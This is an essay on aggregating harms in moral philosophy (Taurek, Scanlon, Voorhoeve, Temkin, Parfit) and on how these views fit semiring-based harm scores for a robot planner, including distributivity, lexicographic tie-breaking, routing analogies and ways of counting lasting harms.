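Caspar Hare's problem arises even in a single choice. Suppose a coin toss determines what each of two plans does, and the amounts of bruising and disclosure involved are not ranked against each other.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | six bruises | three disclosures |
| Y | three disclosures and one bruise | seven bruises |

A fair coin decides the outcome of plans X and Y. If it lands heads, X causes six bruises and Y causes three disclosures and one bruise. If it lands tails, X causes three disclosures and Y causes seven bruises. Each plan therefore has a 50% chance of causing mainly bruises and a 50% chance of causing mainly disclosures. X seems clearly better, because its version of each outcome has one bruise fewer. But X's result is not better than Y's however the coin lands, because the two results are unranked against each other in both cases.

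Hare argues that one should choose X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on whether he is right. A designer still has to take a side, because the result depends on whether the planner first compares the plans or first averages the harms. If it compares the plans separately for heads and for tails, both stay on the list. If it first averages each kind of harm over the two outcomes, X has an expected 3 bruises and 1.5 disclosures and Y has 4 and 1.5, so X dominates Y.

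## Whether many small harms can outweigh a grave one

A planner that counts fractures, bruises and disclosures separately still adds up the bruises. It treats six bruises to six people as one larger harm, although nobody suffers more than one bruise. Some philosophers object to adding harms across people in this way. They treat each harm as one person's claim against a plan and compare plans by weighing one person's claim against another's.

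### Comparing claims one by one

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines having a small supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek objects that they are not worse for David, and that none of the five stands to lose more than David does. "Suffering is not additive in this way", he writes, since many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. If he knew none of the six, he would toss a coin, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

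Taurek also argues from what people may do for themselves. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anybody. Taurek thinks a third party may therefore adopt David's point of view and give him the drug. By the same reasoning, a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, if the arm's owner would be allowed to make that choice.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) identifies the premise this argument depends on, that the bystander ought to do whatever the owner of the arm ought to do. He asks whether some difference between them could make the premise false. An obvious difference is that the owner would lose an arm and the bystander would lose nothing. People may refuse to make great sacrifices, but this doesn't permit someone with no sacrifice to make to do the same. A planning program has no arm to lose and no friends to favour, so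 there seems to be even less justification for it to let the stranger die.

The coin toss also causes trouble when the groups overlap. Suppose that plan A kills David, plan B kills the five, and plan C kills four of the same five. C is clearly better than B, because it spares one person and harms nobody else. But Taurek would presumably toss a coin between A and B, and also between A and C. A and B are then unranked, like the injury and the breach of trust, and a planner could switch from C to A and later from A to B, ending with a plan that kills one more person than C. Taurek admits in a footnote that it is not obvious how his view handles overlapping groups, and he sets them aside. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject his position.

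T. M. Scanlon's best-known case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), involves very unequal harms. Jones is lying in the transmitter room of a television station with heavy equipment on his arm. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Freeing him requires turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks one should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Bertram (2006) quotes the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* and doubts that most people would agree.

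A planner that adds up harms could easily leave Jones where he is. If his hour of shocks has a weight of 10 and 500 million people are watching, the planner rescues him only if missing fifteen minutes of football has a weight below 0.00000002 for each viewer.

### Scoring a plan by its worst harm

If claims don't add up, the natural score for a plan is the weight of the worst thing it does to anyone. The operations are

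a ⊗ b = max(a, b)

a ⊕ b = min(a, b)

"No weight" is 0 and the absolute weight is ∞, as in the tropical semiring, and all the semiring laws hold. For example, the distributive law gives max(3, min(1, 10)) = min(max(3, 1), max(3, 10)) = 3. Batz and colleagues list the version with max and min exchanged as the "bottleneck semiring", which can be used to find the route whose narrowest point is widest.

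The three plans now score 10, 1 and 3. P2 wins again, and it would still win if it bruised six million people.

This score has two practical advantages over a sum. It needs only an order of severity, so it works with grades that a designer can't meaningfully add. It also counts a persistent harm only once, however long the statement describing it stays true.

For the same reason, the maximum doesn't depend on the number of victims. A plan that kills two people scores no worse than a plan that kills one. Once a death is unavoidable, the score gives the planner no reason to avoid any further harm up to and including another death, which violates Strong Pareto. Taurek would also reject this score, since he denies that the person with the most to lose always comes first.

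The tie is sometimes right, however. Frances Kamm considers a choice between saving A and saving B while also curing C's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat is irrelevant and should not deprive A of an equal chance of survival. The maximum ties the two options, because each leaves one person dead. But suppose the same person dies under both plans and one plan also bruises a bystander. The maximum still ignores the bruise, although there is no reason to, since nobody's chance of survival depends on the choice.

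A designer can break the ties by counting how many people suffer the worst harm under each plan, then how many suffer the next worst, and so on. This method is close to what economists call leximin, and is the same as the list of weights described earlier with one tier for each level of severity. It ranks a plan that causes one death above a plan that causes two. But under this method, any number of people could lose their legs to prevent a single death.

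### Letting only serious claims count

Many people want to add up some harms but not others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. One ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, and one ought to save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Kamm and Scanlon had defended similar views, which philosophers call "limited aggregation". Voorhoeve's version, Aggregate Relevant Claims, works as follows:

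- Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, and claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
- A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be.
- A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
- One should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

These theories are mostly about whom to rescue, whereas a damage score is used to compare plans that harm people. If two plans harm different groups, choosing one plan spares the group the other would have harmed, so the same arithmetic applies. Many deontologists would still demand a stronger justification for causing a harm than for failing to prevent it.

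A rule that lets only relevant claims count against a graver one needs a test of relevance. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks whether a person may put her own claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend her own resources on preventing that rather than on saving a stranger's life. Her claim is therefore relevant to a death, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one. Nobody may cure his own headache instead of saving a stranger's life, so headaches don't count against a death at all.

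John Halstead objected that such modifications are ad hoc unless something besides the common judgments justifies them. Voorhoeve replies that moral principles normally gain support from both judgments about cases and deeper ideals. The sympathy test has independent content, because most people already believe they may favour themselves to some extent. But it relies on a step from what a person may do for herself to what a third party should count, which resembles the step Parfit questioned in Taurek's argument. The debate continues under the name "the Relevance View", which Mann (2026) defends and develops.

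### A ranking that goes round in a circle

In a numerical example, a death is a claim of strength 1,000, a lost leg 100 and a severe headache 10. A claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. One plan kills one person, another causes 20 people to lose a leg, and a third gives 300 people a severe headache.

| Comparison | Totals of relevant claims | Worse plan |
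|---|---|---|
| one death and twenty lost legs | 1,000 and 2,000 | the lost legs |
| twenty lost legs and 300 headaches | 2,000 and 3,000 | the headaches |
| 300 headaches and one death | 0 and 1,000 | the death |

The legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the legs, and the death is worse than the headaches. If ⊕ keeps the less bad plan of each pair, the result depends on the brackets:

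(death ⊕ legs) ⊕ headaches = death ⊕ headaches = headaches

death ⊕ (legs ⊕ headaches) = death ⊕ legs = death

(death ⊕ headaches) ⊕ legs = headaches ⊕ legs = legs

A planner could therefore choose any of the three plans, depending on which two it happened to compare first.

No other choice of ⊕ would help, because the order that a semiring defines is always transitive. If a ⊕ b = b and b ⊕ c = c, then

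a ⊕ c = a ⊕ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c = b ⊕ c = c.

In a semiring, if b is at least as good as a and c is at least as good as b, then c is at least as good as a, so a semiring cannot represent a ranking that goes in a circle.

Voorhoeve's test would probably break this circle, since nobody may let a stranger lose a leg to spare himself a headache. But a longer circle would replace it, because a circle needs only a chain of harms in which each is relevant to the next more serious one, while the least serious is not relevant to the most serious. A defender of limited aggregation would find it hard to deny that such chains exist without drawing a sharp line somewhere.

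A designer could instead compare all the available plans at once and measure every claim against the strongest claim in any of them. With the three plans above, the death makes the headaches irrelevant, so the planner chooses the plan that causes headaches. If the fatal plan becomes unavailable, the headaches count again, and the planner switches to the plan in which twenty people lose a leg. Its choice between these two plans therefore depends on whether a third plan, which it would never choose, is available. Voorhoeve discusses the objection that his rule makes priorities depend on which alternatives are available, but does not regard it as decisive.

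This version is also hard to compute. The backward calculation saves work by discarding plans early, but here even a plan that is worse in every respect can affect the final choice by making other claims irrelevant. The planner would therefore have to keep a record of every combination of harms until the end.

### Two lesser evils that make a greater one

Limited aggregation can also go wrong when harms are combined. Under the same rule, twenty headaches (200) are worse than one lost leg (100), and a death (1,000) is worse than an injury just short of death (990). If one plan causes the headaches and the death, and another causes the lost leg and the near-fatal injury, the headaches are no longer relevant, because each is less than a tenth as strong as the near-fatal injury. The lost leg is still relevant, because it is exactly a tenth as strong as the death. The first plan totals 1,000 and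 the second 1,090, so the second is ranked as worse even though it combines the two lesser harms.

Reversals of this kind are one half of a "fatal dilemma" that Joe Horton posed in 2018. According to Hart's summary in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, the other half is that a losing group can overtake a winning group even though it gains fewer and weaker claims than the winning group does.

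Semirings don't allow such reversals. The distributive law implies that replacing part of a plan with something at least as good never makes the plan worse, and we can apply this first to the headaches and then to the death. So limited aggregation would not fit a semiring even if its ranking had no cycles.

Victor Tadros defended a localized form of limited aggregation in 2019. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes him as holding that a claim to be saved from death defeats a lost finger's power to create a duty. If this defeat is only local, a small claim that is powerless against a death can still count against another small claim in the same comparison. In the example, the death would then outweigh the near-fatal injury and the headaches would outweigh the leg, so the reversal would disappear. The circle would remain, because each of its plans contains only one kind of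 harm.

Hart denies that Horton's dilemma refutes these theories. Hart emphasizes that in all of them, what is permissible from a person's perspective depends partly on competing claims. That makes some reversals easier to accept. For example, a person with a headache might reasonably press her claim against someone who will lose a leg, but withdraw it when she learns that someone else may die. This defends the theories as accounts of what people owe one another. But a planner built on one of them would still make choices between parts of a plan that don't predict its choices between whole plans.

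### A fixed line between minor and serious harms

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) describe another form of limited aggregation, which uses a fixed threshold of well-being. Any gain below the threshold takes priority over every gain above it, and gains on the same side add up. The reasoning is that harms that seriously impair a person's ability to lead a good life differ in kind from harms that don't. If paraplegia and death are both below the threshold and headaches are above it, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

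A list with two weights expresses a simple version of this view. The ranking then has no cycles and the backward calculation works, but it is still hard to decide where to draw the line between tiers.

Dutch health policy uses a similar cut-off. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The Netherlands' Institute for Healthcare accepts treatments at up to €20,000 per QALY gained for illnesses that cause a patient to lose between 0.1 and 0.4 QALY a year. The limit rises to €50,000 for a loss between 0.4 and 0.7, and to €80,000 for a greater loss. Illnesses that cause a loss below 0.1 do not qualify for money that could fund life-saving treatment, however many patients have them.

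Standard cost-effectiveness analysis has no such cut-off. Luptakova and Voorhoeve consider an ailment that deprives a person of one-thousandth of a QALY a year from age 20 to 80. Under the standard analysis, a thousand cases outweigh the death of a healthy 20-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 80. A Norwegian proposal gives triple weight to the largest health burdens, which raises the number of cases needed to three thousand.

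### From torture to a speck of dust

The Archimedean condition says that enough instances of any small harm are together worse than any given grave harm. The main argument for it starts from the fact that any fixed line between small and grave harms separates harms that are almost equally bad. Alastair Norcross used this argument in the 1990s to defend the claim that enough headaches are worse than a death. In 2007 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it an extreme form, asking whether it would be worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eyes of 3↑↑↑3 people. That number is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower about 7.6 trillion levels high. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse.

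Let h₀ be fifty years of torture and let h₁, h₂, …, hₖ be a series of harms, each slightly less bad than the one before, which ends with the speck. The argument then runs:

1. For any number m of cases of one harm in the series, some larger number n of cases of the next harm is worse.
2. If x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z.
3. Therefore, some number of dust specks is worse than one case of torture.

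The first premise is very plausible for each step. Fifty years of torture for one person seems less bad than fifty years minus a second for ten people, and the next step is similar. If having ten times as many victims always outweighs the drop in severity, then after a hundred steps, 10¹⁰⁰ specks are worse than the torture. Yudkowsky's number is vastly larger.

Larry Temkin uses such arguments to question the second premise. He thinks that people judge similar harms mainly by adding them up, but judge very different harms mainly by how bad they are for each person. Each step can then be correct while the conclusion is false. This reasonably describes how many people think, but it produces the same circular rankings as limited aggregation, so a planner's choice would again depend on the order in which it compared the plans.

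Someone who keeps transitivity and a complete ranking but rejects the conclusion must reject the first premise at some step. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that such a series must contain a harm with weak superiority over its neighbour, meaning that enough cases of it are worse than any number of cases of the next harm. Otherwise, for any number of cases of one harm, some number of cases of the next would be at least as bad, and repeating this step would lead from the torture to some number of specks at least as bad.

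Weak superiority may be acceptable, because it might take a thousand cases of the more serious harm to outweigh any number of slightly less serious ones. But if the damage score is in a semiring that ranks every pair, weak superiority implies trumping. Somewhere in the series, one case would then be worse than any number of cases that each last a second less. I find this harder to believe than the claim about dust specks, which is also hard to believe.

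Derek Parfit preferred to say that some steps are unranked, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument for populations, where each step adds people but slightly lowers the quality of life. If two neighbouring populations are unranked, transitivity no longer implies that the last population in the series is better than the first. The same reply works for a series of harms.

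However, the break must remain no matter how many victims are added. If a billion more victims could turn an unranked step into a ranked one, a proponent could restate the argument with a billion more victims. Chang concedes that such persistence is generally implausible, since a large enough raise can settle a choice between two careers that were on a par, but she thinks it may be plausible in a series of this kind.

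A designer can at least build a consistent ranking with this property. Suppose that pains range from 1 to 100 in intensity, and that serious pain might reasonably begin at either 30 or 60. The planner scores each plan twice, with a two-tier list for each boundary, and counts one plan as worse only if it is worse on one list and no better on the other. A single pain of 100 is worse than any number of pains of 1, because it is worse on both lists. A single pain of 30 is unranked against a large enough number of pains of 29. The single pain is worse on the list with the boundary at 30, but the many pains are worse on the list with the boundary at 60, where both fall in the lower tier and are added up. The planner can handle such cases by keeping the set of undominated scores, as with separate totals for separate harms, though several plans may again remain.

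### Small chances of a grave harm

Huemer argued that strict priority also has a more practical problem. Suppose one plan carries a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone and another is certain to bruise y people. With deaths in the first tier and bruises in the second, the expected scores are (0.000000001, 0) and (0, y). A planner who follows strict priority compares the first numbers and chooses the bruises, however large y is. An additive planner who gives a death a weight of 1,000,000 and a bruise a weight of 1 would score the risk at 0.001 and accept it to avoid a single bruise.

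Almost everything a robot does in a building full of people has a tiny chance of causing a fatal accident, and two plans will rarely have exactly the same chance. The first tier would therefore settle nearly every choice, and the lower tiers would rarely matter.

Ignoring risks below a threshold, such as one in a million, is the obvious remedy, but it creates new problems. If the planner applies the threshold to each step, it can ignore ten million steps that each carry an independent one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone, although together they have a 63% chance of doing so. If it applies the threshold to whole plans, adding the same step to two plans can reverse their ranking, which violates the distributive law. Suppose plan A carries a 0.6-in-a-million risk of death and causes no bruises, while plan B carries no risk of death and causes five bruises. A is better because its risk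 is below the threshold. If both plans then gain a step with a further risk of 0.5 in a million, A's total risk rises above the threshold, to about 1.1 in a million, while B's is only 0.5, so B is better. A planner that compared the plans before adding the shared step would have discarded the wrong one. The result also depends on whether the planner treats a day's work as one plan or a hundred.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach defend absolute priorities using orthodox expected utility theory. A variant of the earlier formula for fractures and bruises shows how this can work. It gives a plan with x deaths and y bruises the score x + y/(y + 1,000,000). One certain death is worse than any number of bruises, but a single bruise weighs about as much as a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a million bruises weigh as much as a 50% chance. The planner can therefore accept a small risk of death to avoid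 minor harms.

But later victims then count for much less than earlier ones. After the first hundred million bruises, another hundred million together count for less than a 0.5% chance of death. Each of these later victims is hurt as much as the first, and it is hard to explain to them why their bruises matter so little.

### Before and after the outcome is known

Norcross also pointed to speed limits. A lower limit on motorways would save lives and most drivers would lose only some time, yet few people think governments must impose one. This looks like a case in which many small inconveniences outweigh deaths. Critics of aggregation can reply that nobody sacrifices an identified person for convenience, and that each driver accepts a small risk in return for shorter journeys.

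Whether this reply works depends on when one compares the claims. Suppose 100 million people are about to have a headache, and a planner can prevent this only by exposing each of them to an independent one-in-ten-million chance of death. Before the outcome is known (*ex ante*), each person has a claim of strength 10 to avoid a certain headache and a claim of strength 0.0001 to avoid the risk of death, using the strengths above, so everyone has reason to prefer the risk. After the outcome is known (*ex post*), about ten people will have died. Their claims are so strong that the headaches don't count against them, so the planner should have allowed the headaches.

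The *ex post* comparison rules out a policy that everyone affected would have chosen for themselves. The *ex ante* comparison gives too much weight to ignorance about who will die. If a database contained the names of the ten people who would die, they would have claims against death itself rather than against a small risk of it. The policy would then be unacceptable, though it would cause the same deaths and prevent the same headaches. It would be strange if the planner could make it acceptable by not opening the database.

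The *ex ante* comparison also needs more information than the designer's test provides. The planner has to add up each person's risks separately over the whole plan before it can compare the strongest claims, because ten risks to one person create a much stronger claim than one risk to each of ten people.

Further problems arise if the planner decides about the 100 million people one at a time. In each decision, one person gets either a headache or a tiny risk of death, and the risk is clearly better for that person. If the planner chooses the risk every time, the result is the ten expected deaths that the *ex post* comparison rules out in a single choice. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) argues against limited aggregation using cases that combine risk with several decisions.

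Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that similar arguments work even when no risk is involved, and concludes that the underlying conflict is between limited aggregation and certain principles about choices over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with common intuitions about parity and about people's permission to favour themselves. Rejecting them may save limited aggregation as a moral theory, but the backward calculation depends on a principle of this kind, since it assumes that the best plan from the start consists of the best choices from each later state.

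### What the public thinks

Supporters of limited aggregation often appeal to common sense, but until recently they had little evidence about what most people think. Luptakova and Voorhoeve surveyed people in the UK through an online panel. They excluded 53 respondents who didn't rank the three conditions in the intended order of severity and four faulty responses, leaving 389 of the original 446.

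Respondents advised a health system that could pay for only one of two programmes. One would cure a fatal disorder, and the other would cure either paraplegia or a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. Respondents first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 people. Those who chose the fatal disorder were then asked how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding. They could name a number, say that there was one but they didn't know it, or say that no number was large enough.

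For the nail disease, 71% said that no number was large enough, compared with 13% for paraplegia. In an earlier online survey, reported by Voorhoeve, Rueger asked 532 people similar questions with a mild headache as the minor harm. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list.

| Can enough cases outweigh a death? | UK sample | Philosophy survey |
|---|---|---|
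| Paraplegia yes, minor harm yes | 12% | 4.1% |
| Paraplegia yes, minor harm no | 33% | 63.9% |
| Paraplegia no, minor harm no | 12% | 31.2% |
| Other answers | 44% | 0.8% |

Limited aggregation was the most common of the recognized views in both samples, and full aggregation had little support. But the philosophy survey probably attracted people interested in the topic, and its figures are poor evidence of what the public thinks. In the UK sample, the largest group gave answers that fit none of the three views. Most of this group gave equal priority to curing 100 people of a fatal disorder and curing 100 of a less serious condition. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some may hold a view like Taurek's, on which one may side with anyone who could permissibly put herself first. Others may simply have disliked the choice.

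The UK percentages also depend on how one classifies the answers. In the table, answers of equal priority count as compatible with the standard views if the respondent saw little difference in severity between the conditions. Without that allowance, support for limited aggregation falls to 25% and support for full aggregation to 10%.

Earlier studies found a similar pattern with different conditions. In 1996, Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many people would have to be cured of a minor cyst or debilitating headaches to match the benefit of saving ten lives. About 40% said that no number would be enough for cysts, but only 5% said this for headaches. In a larger American study by Damschroder and colleagues in 2007, 40% of participants would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than cure up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, while 7% would do so when the alternative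 was curing paraplegia.

These results are evidence against claiming that the public wants harms simply added up. They are weaker evidence about which harms can outweigh others, because people find it hard to imagine very large numbers, and respondents who say "no number is large enough" may be expressing that difficulty. None of the surveys led respondents through a series of small steps from the grave harm to the minor one, so it is unclear how many would keep their answer once they saw which step it required them to reject.

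## Whether total damage is the sum of its parts

The surveys asked people to compare groups of patients whose harms were fixed in advance. A plan causes harm one step at a time, so a planner also needs to decide how the harm already done affects the choice of the next step. In Majer and Sedlár's method, earlier harm can never reverse the ranking of what may follow, because the distributive law lets a planner compare two continuations first and add the earlier harm afterwards. Earlier harm can at most produce a tie, as it does when its weight is ∞.

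Adding up harms is easy to accept when they are unrelated, such as a bruise and a disclosure, but some harms interact. Suppose a hospital's robot must either disclose Ann's date of birth (weight 1) or sprain her ankle (weight 2). The disclosure is normally the lesser harm. But if the robot has already disclosed her account number, a thief may need only her date of birth to empty the account, and the sprain is then the lesser harm.

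The law also affects how harm is spread among people. Suppose Ben bruises slightly more easily than Ann, so a bruise to him has a slightly higher weight. A planner that must bruise one of them in each of six steps will choose Ann every time, because her earlier bruises don't affect the next comparison.

A designer can handle such cases without giving up the law by recording the relevant history in the program's state. The backward calculation finds a separate value for every state, so the designer can add a damage statement, "someone has both Ann's account number and her date of birth", with a weight of 7. Disclosing her date of birth then adds 8 to the total damage if her account number has already been disclosed and 1 if it hasn't. The assumption behind the law is therefore that the past affects the ranking only through what the state records. The designer must know in advance which past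 events matter, and each one can double the number of states.

### Smallest worst harm first, then smallest total

A designer can also violate the distributive law by accident. Someone who dislikes adding up harms to different people might rank plans by their worst single harm and use the total only to break ties, so that a plan that kills one person ranks above a plan that kills two. This combined method violates the distributive law, even though the worst-harm score and the total each obey it on their own.

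Suppose a planner must choose between three sprains, weighted 2 each, and the disclosure of one record, weighted 3. The sprains rank better because their worst harm is smaller. Now suppose an earlier, unavoidable step has already disclosed a different record.

| Harms | Worst harm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| three sprains | 2 | 6 |
| one disclosure | 3 | 3 |
| earlier disclosure and three sprains | 3 | 9 |
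| earlier disclosure and another disclosure | 3 | 6 |

Both complete plans have a worst harm of 3, so they are ranked by total, and the plan with two disclosures comes first. The backward calculation misses this plan because it starts with the later choice, where it keeps the sprains and discards the disclosure. It then adds the earlier harm and returns a total of 9, when 6 was available. The error has no upper limit. With a hundred sprains instead of three, the calculation would return a total of 203 and would still have discarded the plan with a total of 6.

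Network engineers know this problem well, because routers also build long routes from short ones. The first lesson in Griffin's (2012) *What Have We Learned from Reverse-Engineering the Internet's Inter-domain Routing Protocol* is that some realistic metrics are not distributive. Sobrinho (2005), in *An Algebraic Theory of Dynamic Network Routing*, calls the key property "isotonicity", which means that if one route is at least as good as another, it stays at least as good when the same link extends both. He proves that with this property, if every router's choice is the best one given its neighbours' choices, the resulting routes are the best overall, and that without it there is always some network in which they are not. In his construction, a router has two routes to a destination and advertises only the better one to its neighbour. Adding the link to the neighbour reverses their order,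 so the neighbour never receives the route that would be better for it.

Putting the two measures into one formula doesn't help. Sobrinho discusses the Interior Gateway Routing Protocol, whose metric combines the length of a route with the capacity of its narrowest link. He shows that its routers settle on stable routes, but not always on the best ones. A damage score equal to the total plus four times the worst harm has the same defect. The three sprains score 6 + 8 = 14 and the disclosure 3 + 12 = 15, so the sprains rank as less harmful. Adding the earlier disclosure to both changes the scores to 9 + 12 = 21 and 6 + 12 = 18, and the sprains then rank as more harmful.

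Gurney and Griffin, in *Lexicographic products in metarouting*, work out exactly when a ranking with a first measure and a tie-breaker obeys the law. They extend a theorem that the mathematician T. Saitô published in 1970. Each measure must obey the law by itself, and at least one of two further conditions must hold:

- The first measure is cancellative, meaning that if c ⊗ a = c ⊗ b, then a = b. Adding the same harm to two different scores never makes them equal.
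- The tie-breaker is condensed, meaning that c ⊗ a = c ⊗ b for all a, b and c. Adding any harm removes every difference between two scores.

A condensed tie-breaker would be almost useless for recording damage, so in practice the first measure has to be cancellative. Addition is cancellative as long as the weights are finite, but the maximum isn't, because max(3, 2) = max(3, 3). In the example, this new tie makes the total matter.

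One repair is to reverse the order of the measures, comparing totals first and using the worst harm only to break ties. This obeys the law, but it won't satisfy a designer whose first priority was to avoid grave harms.

Comparing the harms one by one, from the worst downward, keeps the original priority. Before the earlier disclosure, the planner compares 2, 2, 2 with 3 and prefers the sprains because their worst harm is less severe. Afterwards, the planner compares 3, 2, 2, 2 with 3, 3. The shared disclosure cancels out in first place, and the planner still prefers the sprains because 2 is less severe than 3 in second place. This ranking is the list of weights with one tier for each level of severity. The counts in every tier add up along the plan, and addition is cancellative, so the list meets Gurney and Griffin's condition.

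A designer who still prefers to rank plans by worst harm and then by total can get the right answer by discarding fewer plans. Van Mieghem and Kuipers, in *Concepts of Exact QoS Routing Algorithms*, describe methods for finding routes that meet several requirements at once, such as limits on delay and on lost data. These methods keep several candidate routes at each point and discard only dominated ones. In the example, the planner would keep both (2, 6) and (3, 3), add the earlier disclosure to get (3, 9) and (3, 6), and choose between them at the end. This routing problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Van Mieghem and Kuipers report that the slow cases seem to arise only in specially constructed networks, which is encouraging, but a hospital robot's plans may not resemble communication networks.

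### Charging for the same harm again and again

A score can obey the distributive law and still count harms wrongly. Majer and Sedlár insert their test after every instruction, so a harm adds more to the score the longer the statement describing it stays true. Suppose Ann breaks her wrist in the first step of a four-step plan and the statement is "Ann has a fracture". The statement is true at all four tests, and each adds 10, for a total of 40. A plan that breaks three people's wrists in its last step scores 30, so the planner ranks it as better.

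The planner also has an incentive to delay any harm it is going to cause, because a fracture in the last step adds 10 to the score and the same fracture in the first step adds 40. The score also depends on how the programmer divides an action into instructions. If the programmer replaces "carry Ann to the ward" with "lift Ann", "walk to the ward" and "put Ann down", the test runs three times instead of once and the score rises by 20, though the robot moves in exactly the same way.

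A lasting harm can be worse than a brief one, as with pain, but this does not justify the repeated charge, because the number of instructions is a bad measure of time. A designer who wants to charge for duration should set a weight per hour and multiply it by the hours each action takes. The charge also has to cover the time after the plan ends. If the robot breaks someone's wrist a minute before reaching its goal, the wrist still takes weeks to heal.

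If the weight of 10 is meant to cover the whole fracture, the test should charge for the change of state. The program stores the old truth value before each action p and compares it with the new one:

*before* := *fracture*; p; if *fracture* and not *before* then 10 else 0

Splitting an instruction now makes no difference, because the fracture begins only once. Each person needs a separate statement, or a second person's fracture would not be counted if it began while the first person's lasted. The test can still undercount harm if a programmer combines several actions into one instruction, because it can't detect a pain that starts and stops within that instruction.

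Another approach is to score harm only once the plan is finished. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), assign a number to each fact and value a plan by adding up the numbers for the facts that are true in its final state. This avoids counting the same harm repeatedly, but it ignores an injury that heals before the end. They leave it to the modeller to carry earlier facts forward, and mention doing so with "harm facts" that become true when a harm occurs and stay true. In a weighted program, the function f can score these facts in the final state, so the program needs no tests at earlier steps.

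A planner can also evaluate the whole history. Grandi, Lorini and Parker do this in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, using values written in temporal logic, so a plan violates "Ann never has a fracture" at most once, however many she has. They note that an earlier system by Dennis and colleagues can keep track of repeated violations because its rules link particular actions to particular values. However, that system can only handle values that a single action can violate.

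The table compares the four methods for a weight of 10. For the whole history, the assumption is a single charge if the statement is ever true.

| Ann's fracture in a four-step plan | Test after every step | Change of state | Final state | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| begins in step 1 and lasts | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| begins in step 1 and heals in step 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| begins in step 1, heals in step 2, recurs in step 3 and lasts | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
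| exists before the plan and lasts | 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Penalizing the change of state is the most natural way to count the fractures that occur during the plan. The final-state method has one advantage, in that it gives the planner a reason to treat a fracture Ann already has.

### Overlapping statements

None of these repairs helps when two damage statements describe the same harm. Suppose "Ann has an injury" has a weight of 4 and "Ann has a fracture" has a weight of 10. Every fracture is an injury, so a fracture adds 14 to the total damage. A disclosure makes only one statement true and still adds 3, so the designer has unintentionally made fractures count for more relative to disclosures.

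Subtracting the overlap would require a negative weight, which the tropical semiring does not have. The designer can more simply give "fracture" a weight of 6, to represent how much worse a fracture is than a lesser injury, or replace the first statement with "Ann has an injury other than a fracture".

Overlaps between causes and effects are harder to find. "Ann has a fracture", "Ann is in pain" and "Ann can't work" may all be true because of one accident. Adding their weights may count some of the harm twice, depending on what the 10 for a fracture was meant to include. If the 10 came from asking people how bad it is to break a wrist, they were probably already thinking of the pain and the lost wages.

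Double counting doesn't change the ranking of plans if it affects everything equally. Lindner and colleagues model a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. They give the one person's survival a value of 1 and his death −1, and give the survival of the five 5 and their deaths −5. Diverting the trolley then scores 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. The scores differ by 8, although the outcomes differ by only four lives, because each life counts as a survival under one plan and a death under the other. This doubling applies to every life, so the ranking stays the same. But if a designer gave damage to the trolley a value of −1, with no matching value for an undamaged trolley, a death would count twice as much as the damage, even though both were assigned −1.

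### When the scale runs out

In Sedlár's finite tropical semiring, a plan's total becomes ∞ once it passes the limit, and adding fifty more fractures doesn't change it. The distributive law still holds, so checking the algebra wouldn't reveal the problem.

The law also fails for a scale that stops at its highest number instead of jumping to ∞, if the scale has a tie-breaker. Suppose the scale stops at 100 and the planner uses time to break ties. One way to continue causes 60 units of damage and takes 20 minutes, and another causes 90 and takes 19. The first is better. But if an earlier step has already caused 50 units, both totals are counted as 100, and the planner chooses the second, causing 30 more units of damage to save a minute.

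Gurney and Griffin give a capped sum as an example of a measure that isn't cancellative. It can still serve as the first measure if a plan that reaches the cap gets a single worst value that replaces its entire record, including the time. The two continuations then tie. Gurney and Griffin add that a full treatment would have to distinguish a weight that is the least preferred from one that signals an error, such as a number out of range. A damage score needs the same distinction. The safest course is to set the cap above any total that a reasonable plan could reach, and to treat a plan that exceeds it as a sign that the scale is too short.

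### Harm that happens and harm the planner causes

If harm is tested after every instruction, the patient who arrives with a fracture adds 30 to the harm score of a three-step plan and 50 to that of a five-step plan. The planner would therefore disclose six records, which adds 18, to finish two steps sooner. Counting the fracture only once removes this incentive. But one might think it shouldn't count against the planner at all, because the planner didn't break her wrist.

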